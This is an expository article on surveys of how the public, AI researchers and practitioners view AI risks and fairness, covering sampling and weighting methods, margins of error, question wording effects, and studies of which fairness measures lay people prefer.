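# Surveys of how the public and AI practitioners see the risks of AI

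## What surveys of attitudes to AI measure

Pollsters, universities and artificial intelligence (AI) companies survey people about AI to learn what they expect of it, what worries them about it and what they want companies and governments to do. Survey researchers call such views attitudes, meaning fairly lasting orientations towards a particular thing. *Measurement and Analysis of Public Opinion* (2022) distinguishes attitudes from values, which are more general moral orientations with no particular object. For example, wanting AI development to slow down is an attitude to AI, while caring about fairness is a value that may lead someone to support or oppose a given AI system.

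Most of these surveys cover one of three populations: the general public, AI practitioners, or AI researchers. The general public usually means all adults in a country. Practitioners work on teams that build or deploy AI products, in any role, technical or not. AI researchers publish or present work on AI, and many are also practitioners. The definition of "AI expert" varies by study, but it usually means an author or presenter at AI conferences.

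Worries about AI fall into two groups, present harms and existential risk. Present harms are those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, privacy loss and job loss. A research community took them up in the second half of the 2010s, after journalists and computer scientists showed that risk scores in American courts and commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes about some groups than about others. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A small circle of philosophers and computer scientists worked on it from the 2000s, arguing that a system more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in large numbers about a decade later. The two communities sometimes clash. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*,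 O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that affect people unequally.

Opinion matters to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the values that people intend. People intend different things, so someone has to decide whose values a system follows. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no laboratory measurement can determine. Developers and lawmakers already make both decisions, whether or not they consult anyone else.

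Critics of these surveys rightly object that majority opinion does not settle what is right or true. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71% of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. This figure measures their expectations and does not show what will happen to jobs. A majority can also favour a rule that wrongs a minority. Surveying experts helps only to a limited extent. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys in which researchers put a probability on human extinction, as if working on AI gave them special knowledge of the future. But whether people would accept a given risk or regard a given decision as fair depends partly on their attitudes, and a well-made survey is direct evidence of those.

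### Who answers

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions, runs a panel recruited this way and has asked it about AI since 2021. According to the *Methodology* (2026) for its June 2026 survey, Pew takes a random sample of households from a postal address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mails each one a letter with a small payment, and picks the adult with the next birthday. Those who join then answer surveys from time to time, nearly all of them online.

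Pew selects addresses at random, but people choose whether to respond. For the June survey, 12% of those Pew approached had answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited had agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the panellists sampled completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. The 86% covers only the panellists sampled for this survey, while the 3% also accounts for people lost at each earlier stage.

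Pew uses weighting to correct for some of the differences between its respondents and the adult population. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each of those respondents counts roughly double. Pew weights on age, education, race, party, religion, frequency of internet use and the 2024 presidential vote, among other things. The correction works only if the people in a group who answered resemble those who did not.

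An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. The pollster then adjusts the sample to resemble the population. Many polls on AI use opt-in samples, which are fast and cheap. In 2021 Pew Research Center put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 people in all, and compared the answers with official figures on 28 matters such as voting, health and work. According to its report *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points, against 3.6 for the probability panels. This is a problem for AI polling because news coverage of it often focuses on young people's attitudes.

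Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about things that could not be true. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed at least one of four such checks (18% of the sample) nearly eliminated the habit of answering "yes" to everything. Matching respondents to voter records made that habit more common in the remaining sample, mainly because it excluded honest people who would not give their names. If 6% of adults in an opt-in poll without such screening claim some startling belief about AI, bogus answers could therefore account for all of them.

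Probability panels have critics too. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that when two or three people in a hundred respond, researchers should not assume that they resemble the rest, and that weighting can make things worse. Their reasoning would also apply to surveys about AI. If people without degrees seldom answer, and the few who do are unusually keen on technology, giving them more weight corrects the sample's education mix but exaggerates the public's enthusiasm for AI. In an earlier analysis of polls before the 2020 American election, Enns found that all 81 probability samples overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Enns and Marshall also note that Pew's three opt-in samples of 2021 used simple quotas, and that better methods exist.

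Researchers on both sides of the debate over probability and opt-in samples work for organizations that sell surveys. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which offers both kinds of sample. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), who make the opposite case in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, work for NORC, which has its own probability panel. They cite fraud by AI programs among the new dangers to opt-in surveys, whereas Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the online sample provider Prolific, think that other researchers have overstated this danger. No census records how many people worry about AI, so researchers have to infer the accuracy of AI polls from questions that do have official answers. On that evidence, a probability panel is still the better default, but a gap of three or four points between a probability poll and an opt-in poll deserves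 little weight.

There is no ready-made list of AI experts to sample from, so researchers have to build their own. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a list built for a 2024 survey from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. It contained 8,377 people in the United States, and Pew had email addresses for 7,933. Pew wrote to all of those, and 1,013 took part, about one in eight. O'Donovan and colleagues instead used a list of people who wrote 43,325 papers on a preprint site. They contacted 99,516 of them around the world, analysed 4,260 replies, and reported a response rate of 7.6%. The two surveys covered different groups of experts. Pew's conferences included business fairs and meetings on ethics and government, while more than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

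Nobody can weight a sample of AI experts to match the whole field, because nobody knows what share of all AI experts are women, work in industry or study ethics. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether the respondents represent all AI experts. Practitioners are even harder to sample, because many never publish and only their employers know who they are.

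### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by a little, through luck. The usual measure of that luck is the 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the fraction who gave a certain answer. If a pollster drew many fresh random samples, about 95% of them would give a result within this margin of the figure for the whole population. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally quote it for that case.

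Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents. With p = 0.5, the plain formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/3,488) ≈ 0.0166, or ±1.7 percentage points. Pew reports ±1.8 because of weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the square of the ratio between the two margins, which here is (1.8/1.66)², or about 1.18. The 3,488 weighted answers therefore carry about as much information as just under 3,000 unweighted ones. The design effect varies from survey to survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its February survey gives ±1.6 for 5,119 respondents, where the plain formula gives ±1.37, and the design effect is roughly 1.4.

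A change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey alone, because chance affects both results. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so for two surveys at ±1.8 points it is about ±2.5. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. If the 2025 survey was about as precise as the later one, chance alone could produce a two-point rise, so concern may or may not have grown. The share who expect fewer jobs went from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The margin for that change is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

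This arithmetic doesn't account for people who never replied or for how the questions were worded. Pew, for instance, worded its concern question differently in 2021, and no formula corrects for that. The formula also assumes that respondents were selected at random. Pew's ±3.1 for its 1,013 experts is exactly what the plain formula gives, but it treats people who chose to answer an email as a random sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for opt-in samples, as Langer (2026) reminded its members at their annual conference.

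### What the wording draws out

Pew Research Center (2026) measures concern by asking respondents whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. This question measures which way a person leans but not salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. To measure salience, a pollster might ask, "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" and see whether respondents mention AI. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still never think about it when choosing whom to vote for.

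The form of a question also affects how AI worries compare with one another. When a survey asks "How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction?" and repeats the question for other dangers, respondents can rate every danger as very worrying. "Which worries you most: job loss, misinformation or human extinction?" makes them choose one. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% of answers fell under existential risk, but O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into some fifty categories, and even the most common, malicious use, got only 11%. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers would have rated existential risk as serious.

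Agreement bias, also called acquiescence bias, is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. It can affect answers to "Do you agree or disagree that AI is developing too fast?" The question "Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace?" contains no statement to agree with. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes this problem in research on false beliefs, where agree-or-disagree and true-or-false questions are common. Surveys of experts also use the agree-or-disagree format. In the London survey, 51% of the researchers agreed with the statement that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas, "is inevitable", but the survey did not define the term.

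Some people have no view until a pollster asks for one. If a survey asks "Do you support or oppose licensing for frontier AI models?", many respondents will never have heard of "frontier AI models" (the most advanced systems of the day), and a good number will answer anyway. In the classic demonstration, interviewers asked about a fictitious law, the "Public Affairs Act". HuffPost recounts that the share of Americans with an opinion on it fell from 24% to 4% once interviewers offered the reply "haven't thought much about this issue". When HuffPost ran its own version online with the pollster YouGov, 15% still gave an opinion, even though "unsure" was an option.

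*Fictitious issues revisited* finds such answers more often among people who call themselves interested in politics, and concludes that respondents guess what the question means and answer that, rather than answering at random. The same thing can happen with real policies. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* studied opinion on the USA Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law that most Americans knew little about. It used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different texts or wordings and compare the answers. Small changes of wording moved opinion a great deal, because people searched the question for clues. Most proposals for governing AI are at least as unfamiliar as that law was.

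Explaining the subject first does not solve the problem. The *Topline questionnaire* of a 2018 American survey on AI opens by defining a "global risk" as something that could significantly harm at least 10 percent of the world's population. Respondents need this kind of definition to understand the questions, but it also makes them think of a catastrophe before they answer. Letting people decline to give an opinion is simpler, though pollsters do not always offer that option. In June 2026, 14% of respondents chose "not sure" on Pew's question about jobs. Pew's question about concern and excitement had no such option, and only 1% gave no answer.

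## How AI practitioners view fairness and other ethical values

Researchers often recruit practitioners by inviting people they know and asking them to pass the invitation on. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which they call the first systematic study of how commercial product teams deal with unfairness. They interviewed 35 people on 25 teams at 10 major companies, then analysed 267 responses to an anonymous online survey. People in any role could take part if their team made products with machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote).

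The interviewers let each person decide what fairness meant. If someone asked for a definition, the interviewers gave a broad one, covering any case where a system works differently for different groups in a way people might object to. In the 29 longer interviews, they asked people to recall a fairness problem their team had run into and imagine returning to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question. The questions people wanted to ask showed what they lacked at work.

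### What product teams lacked

Many interviewees thought the best way to make a product fairer was to change its training data, the examples a system learns from, but most said their team had no process for collecting balanced data. An engineer working on essay-marking software said that to mark African American students fairly, the system needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, and the team's data contained very few. Finding more meant paying people to mark many more essays, unless somebody could tell the team which schools to collect from.

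Of the survey respondents, 65% said that their team had some control over its data, and 58% of those said that they already considered fairness when collecting or selecting it. Collecting more data was the most common way of dealing with a known fairness problem. Of the respondents whose team had tried to fix such a problem (21% of the sample), 73%, or roughly 40 people, had tried it. The percentages have different bases throughout the survey because Holstein and colleagues put follow-up questions only to people whose earlier answers made them relevant.

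Teams also struggled to find problems before their users did. Of all respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious issues only after release, despite testing the product on users. One engineer said that a team learns of a fairness problem "if someone raises hell online". A developer on an image-captioning product had heard from customers that it kept misidentifying major celebrities from some countries. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures of these celebrities, but nobody on the team knew what they all looked like. Of those asked, 62% said that help deciding which groups of people to check would be very or extremely useful. On a separate question, 49% of those asked said that their team had already found possible fairness problems in its products, and 80% of the rest suspected problems that nobody had noticed yet.

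Guidance for particular kinds of product was scarce. Several interviewees had searched the research literature for a way to measure fairness and often found nothing that fitted their product. One manager said that developers have a checklist for accuracy but nothing comparable for fairness. Only 23% of those asked said that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said that it ran automated fairness tests, although only about 70 people were asked. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that ethical frameworks and case studies from their own field would be very or extremely useful.

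Fairness researchers mostly wrote statistical definitions of fairness and designed algorithms that adjust a model until it meets one of them, taking the training data as given. Most of their methods for checking a system required the race or gender of each individual, which many companies did not have. School policies and federal privacy law, for example, typically stop companies from collecting this information about American pupils. A team working on automated hiring had built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. Of the respondents asked, 70% said that ways of checking for unfairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

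The researchers had also concentrated on court risk scores, hiring and face recognition, where a system's errors can be counted for each group. Counting errors works less well for search engines and chatbots. At one company, an image search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men. When the team tested a change, many users objected that the company was manipulating the results. Error rates can't be used to decide which results were fairer. Some teams found simple remedies that involved no fairness algorithm. One image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so its developers replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

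The survey's percentages for what teams would find useful are weak evidence of how much practitioners cared about fairness, because respondents could call a tool useful without having to choose between it and, say, another engineer. It is more informative that 21% said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Even the 21% may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Holstein and colleagues give a similar warning about their interviewees, who may have been unusually motivated, partly because the researchers had sought out teams whose products had received bad press for bias.

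### What has changed since 2019

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI is companies' name for their work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. In studies published up to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work until a researcher raised it, and some believed their work created no ethical issues. In more recent studies, even people with no formal responsible AI duties could explain why responsible AI matters.

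The work has also become more formal. In the early studies, teams that tested for fairness usually did so because of a public incident or because one employee pushed for it. Studies published from 2023 onwards describe established in-house testing procedures and dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialist. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Free software for measuring fairness, which few practitioners knew before 2022, is now in regular use.

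More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. The lack of training leads to mistakes. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant. Others tried to remove gender bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from the remaining data. Even knowledgeable practitioners often have time for only superficial checks, because the product team sets the timetable. Start-ups have even less time and money for this work.

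Some of the apparent growth in awareness may come from a change in whom researchers interviewed. Once companies employed fairness specialists, researchers could recruit them, and such specialists already know about fairness testing. A review that compares early studies with later ones can't fully separate this effect from greater awareness among ordinary developers. The reviewers are also close to their subject, since all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed and five work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company has its own responsible AI programme. This makes the many shortcomings they report more telling.

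Two studies in the review looked more directly at how practitioners' views have changed. In a 2024 paper, Marie Oldfield compared the results of her survey of practitioners with those of Holstein and colleagues. According to Deng and colleagues, a larger share of her respondents saw fairness as an important concern, and she took this as a sign that practitioners in general were giving it more priority. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They told her that people in the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

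Vaast's interviews are the stronger evidence. Oldfield compared two different groups of volunteers using two different surveys, so the gap between them could come from who replied or how she asked. Vaast spoke to the same people twice, which rules out a change in the sample. However, her study covers only 26 people, and talking to a researcher about ethics may have made them pay more attention to the subject afterwards. They were also describing a shift they had seen around them, which they could have noticed without changing their own priorities.

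### Law and company policy as causes

Many practitioners mention a law or a company policy when they explain how they became aware of these issues. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, Americans and Britons often said they first took responsible AI seriously when their employer introduced rules about it. Practitioners in continental Europe, whose awareness was consistently higher, frequently cited European Union law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. Australians cited their government's AI Ethics Principles.

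Law may not be the cause of this pattern. Countries whose people care about privacy may be more likely both to pass privacy laws and to produce engineers who care about it. Deng and colleagues mention other national influences, such as Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how their company is run. Practitioners may also cite a law simply because it is an easy answer.

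The early studies provide better evidence that law matters. Practitioners were already bringing up privacy before most of them had thought about fairness or transparency in AI, and they connected it with the GDPR and a similar law in California. If Europeans and Californians were simply more conscientious, one would expect them to have brought up fairness too, and not just privacy, which recent law had made their employers take seriously.

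Practitioners also describe law having this effect inside companies. An employee who wants time to test a product for bias has to persuade a manager, and "we could be breaking the law" is a better argument than "this would be the right thing to do". The legal argument works especially well in companies that already have a compliance department. A law can help even before it takes effect, because companies prepare for expected regulation by writing policies and hiring people.

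But a law can change practitioners' awareness without changing much of what they do. Finance, recruitment and healthcare have long had laws against discrimination. In studies of these fields, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, in which a company creates the committees and documents a regulator expects but leaves its products the same. They cite earlier research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments whose procedures could satisfy a court without making the workplace fairer.

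### Which values practitioners put first

Practitioners can be well aware of fairness and still care more about privacy, safety or whether a product works. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compares the priorities of practitioners, the American public and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling the data that AI systems learn from.

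| Group | Took part | Left after attention checks | Recruited through | Values chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 743 | 516 | Qualtrics, a survey company, to match the census | Safety, performance and privacy most often |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 | Clickworker, an online task platform | Safety, performance and privacy most often |
| Practitioners | 175 | 140 | An open call on Twitter (156) and mailing lists at a large technology company (19) | Fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public; safety and performance less often |

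Everyone did three tasks. They first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of twelve, each briefly explained. For example, the list described a fair system as one that treats all people equally and works equally well whatever their race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. They then rated how important particular values were in four situations: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants would repay a loan, a marketing company choosing advertisements, and a streaming service recommending films. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict, such as when treating everyone equally would make a system's predictions less accurate.

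The public chose safety most often, with 76% putting it in their top five values. More than 60% also chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners' choices were more spread out, and they picked fairness more often than the public did. But when Jakesch and colleagues controlled for background, including gender, race, education and politics, practitioners rated fairness as slightly less important than the public did. They also gave lower ratings to privacy, safety, accountability and transparency.

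These findings are consistent, because someone who rates fairness 4 out of 5 and everything else 3 will pick fairness first, while someone who rates everything 5 cares more about fairness but has no particular reason to pick it. Practitioners may care less about these values than the public does, as Jakesch and colleagues conclude, or they may just be more reluctant to call a value "extremely important" because they have seen how many things compete for a team's time.

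When values conflicted, the public, crowdworkers and AI practitioners mostly agreed on which to put first. Majorities preferred privacy to both performance and fairness, and safety to both transparency and people's autonomy. The groups disagreed most about whether fairness or performance mattered more. The public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. That lean was no longer statistically significant once Jakesch and colleagues took background into account, so it may have little to do with working on AI. Their paper is inconsistent about crowdworkers, who are less inclined than the public to favour performance according to the text but more inclined according to the regression table.

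Political views better predicted who prioritized fairness. Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to include it in their top five values and 15.5% more likely to prefer it to performance. Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this gap accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to prefer fairness to performance, but they were more likely to prefer it to privacy. Familiarity with machine learning made no difference to either choice, which is evidence against the idea that technical training teaches people to prioritize performance.

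Gender and race mattered more for the ratings. Women and black respondents rated most of the values higher than other people did, but women made up only 40% of the practitioners, compared with 52% of the public, and black respondents only 2.2%, compared with 15%. Jakesch and colleagues attribute about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings to this underrepresentation. Only three or four of the practitioners surveyed were black, so the survey shows almost nothing about what black practitioners in particular think.

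Nearly nine in ten of the practitioners had answered a call on Twitter. People who respond to a post from AI ethics researchers are likely to be interested in the subject already, and may well be more liberal than their colleagues. Even if the 140 practitioners had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about ±8 points, and a gap between practitioners and the public would have to exceed about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Jakesch and colleagues also removed almost a third of the public sample for failing more than one attention check, so the remaining people may match the census less closely.

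Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 people in 20 countries and got a different order. Their questionnaire, in English and Chinese, asked how far people agreed that each of 21 principles was important. Transparency came first, with 78% agreeing, followed by accountability (72%) and privacy (70%). The paper calls some respondents "lawmakers", but they were people who work in law, such as lawyers, not legislators.

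Practitioners in this survey ranked fairness seventh, and lawyers ranked it fifth. Khan and colleagues suggest that practitioners may not know how to implement fairness technically. The ranks make the difference look larger than it is. Because of ties, the practitioners' list has only eight places. Fairness, in seventh, had 39 endorsements, and privacy, in fourth, had 43. It is also unclear whether lawyers cared more about fairness. The results table lists 52 practitioners and 29 lawyers, but the survey had 99 respondents, so 18 are unaccounted for. If there were 52 practitioners, 75% of them endorsed fairness, compared with 72% of lawyers. If everyone who was not a lawyer counts as a practitioner, the practitioners' figure falls to 56%.

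In their review, Deng and colleagues list the survey by Khan and colleagues among those in which practitioners gave fairness a high priority, and they say privacy came first in all four surveys they compared. Neither statement matches the rankings Khan and colleagues published. The review also covers two later surveys, by Aastha Pant and colleagues in 2024 and Lauren Olson and colleagues in 2025, in which practitioners gave fairness and transparency lower priority than reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility.

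These surveys recruited different people and used different lists of values, so their results don't show that practitioners' concern for fairness declined between 2022 and 2025. Jakesch and colleagues allowed only five choices, while Khan and colleagues let people agree with every principle, and most people agreed with most of them. A list can also divide support for the same idea. Khan and colleagues listed "justice" as a separate principle, and slightly more practitioners endorsed it than endorsed fairness. Practitioners who answer such surveys usually call fairness important, but there is no agreement on how it ranks against other values.

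### Stated values and daily work

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. The practitioners recognised that unfair data or models could harm people, and could describe remedies, such as balancing a dataset. But they applied these remedies inconsistently, and often put model performance, deadlines and missing product features ahead of fairness. Many had trouble saying what would count as fair in their own project, or which formal fairness measures applied to it.

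This gap between what practitioners value and what they do appears in most of the research. Deng and colleagues attribute it mainly to how companies allocate money and people. Managers assign engineers to building the model first and leave few to check it. Employees who argue for more checks often meet resistance from their leaders if the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some give up and move to better-funded projects, while others stay and worry that their reviews have become a formality. If this account is right, persuading practitioners that fairness matters will achieve little unless their managers also give them time to work on it.

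Almost all of this evidence is what practitioners say about themselves and their employers. Of the 161 papers in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people, and 28 used surveys. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two reported controlled experiments. Practitioners could easily give answers because they sound good, since few developers would tell a fairness researcher that they don't care about fairness. An anonymous answer also carries no risk, unlike signing an open letter that criticises one's employer.

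Social desirability probably makes practitioners look more committed than they are, and it may also distort how they explain the gap. It is more comfortable to say "my manager gave me no time" than "I didn't think it was worth the effort". But executives report difficulties too. Deng and colleagues cite a survey by Jacques Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, which found that organisations were struggling to put published guidelines on responsible AI into practice. Executives would have every reason to make their companies look good, so when both they and practitioners describe a gap, it is unlikely to be only an excuse.

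Researchers have studied some practitioners much more than others. Most of the studies in the review are about systems that classify or predict, such as credit scoring, and few cover generative AI, which produces text or images. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where pressures may differ from those at older technology firms. Interviews with people who build loan-scoring software may not reflect attitudes at frontier companies.

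Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review describes several studies in which Asian practitioners were enthusiastic about technology and played down ethical problems, but this conclusion partly depends on what researchers count as an ethical problem. In one of these studies, Di Di (2023) compared technology workers in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese workers were more optimistic and hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues present the Chinese workers' optimism as low awareness of responsible AI, but it could equally reflect a concern for fairness between regions, which a questionnaire about race and gender would not measure.

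## Which algorithms lay people judge fair

A product team that tests a system for fairness has to choose what to measure, and reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true and that some gap of the kind ProPublica found was unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

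Mathematics could not say which measure mattered more, so several groups of researchers asked lay people.

### Three measures and why they conflict

Suppose a program flags some defendants as high risk. Let Ŷ = 1 if the program flags a defendant and Y = 1 if the defendant would reoffend, and let G be the defendant's group, a or b. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the program flags.

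Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require the program to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

An employer that interviews 10% of male applicants would also have to interview 10% of female applicants. Chouldechova thinks this measure suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

A program has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the program flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would reoffend whom it misses.

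P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

For a bank, the first line means turning away the same share of reliable borrowers in each group.

Equal predictive value requires a flag to mean the same thing whoever receives it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who would in fact reoffend:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

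ProPublica compared error rates, while the company compared predictive values. To see how the two are related, let p be the base rate, the share of a group that would reoffend. The program correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1 − p who would not reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

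If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR has to differ as well. Take a program with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| All flagged | 542 | 325 |
| False positive rate | 217/500 = 43% | 130/700 = 19% |

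A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. A program can have equal predictive value and equal error rates across the two groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

Equal selection rates don't solve the problem. If the program flagged 400 people in each group and kept its PPV of 0.6, it would miss 52% of future reoffenders in the first group and 20% in the second. To have both equal selection rates and equal error rates, it would have to flag future reoffenders at the same rate as everyone else, which would make it useless.

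In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. These rates depend partly on whom the police catch. But as long as they differ and COMPAS has equal predictive value for both groups, its error rates can't be equal for both.

### What people chose

A program can seem unfair simply because of the information it uses. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten inputs to COMPAS when deciding whether to release someone on bail. Of the respondents, 196 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 380 came from a survey company that matched them roughly to the census.

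Nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers thought it fair to use the defendant's current charges (95%) and own criminal history (94%). Far fewer thought it fair to use the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood (30%), the criminal history of family and friends (26%), or education and behaviour at school (21%). They were divided on personality, which 46% considered fair and 44% unfair. Majorities considered five of the ten inputs unfair, although none was race or gender. The census-matched respondents ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with one another less.

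Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, whether people could choose to change it and whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail. A single statistical model using only these ratings predicted with 88% accuracy whether a Mechanical Turk worker would call an input fair. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what.

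If they are right, better evidence about the causes of crime could settle some arguments about fairness. But people may also reason backwards, calling school grades irrelevant because they already dislike their use. A pilot survey that never mentioned fairness produced almost the same ratings of the properties, so asking about fairness probably did not distort them, though people can still form a view about fairness without being asked.

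*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) tested which formal measure of fairness best matches people's intuitions. One hundred Mechanical Turk workers were given a scenario about predicting crime, and another 100 were given one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker saw up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms and picked the more discriminatory algorithm in each pair. A picture showed ten people's race, gender and true outcome, and each algorithm's predictions for them. Software chose the pairs to narrow down which of four measures the worker seemed to be following.

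Equal selection rates matched the choices of 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other measure matched the choices of more than 4%, and the remaining workers did not clearly follow any measure. Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

The task may have favoured equal selection rates, because counting flags is easier than comparing each flag with what happened later. One worker explained, "It expected only black females to reoffend", which ignores whether they did. Srivastava and colleagues tried a version that calculated every measure for the workers. In the crime scenario, 17 out of 20 still followed equal selection rates. In the cancer scenario only 9 out of 20 did, which is less than half, although the paper describes both results as majorities.

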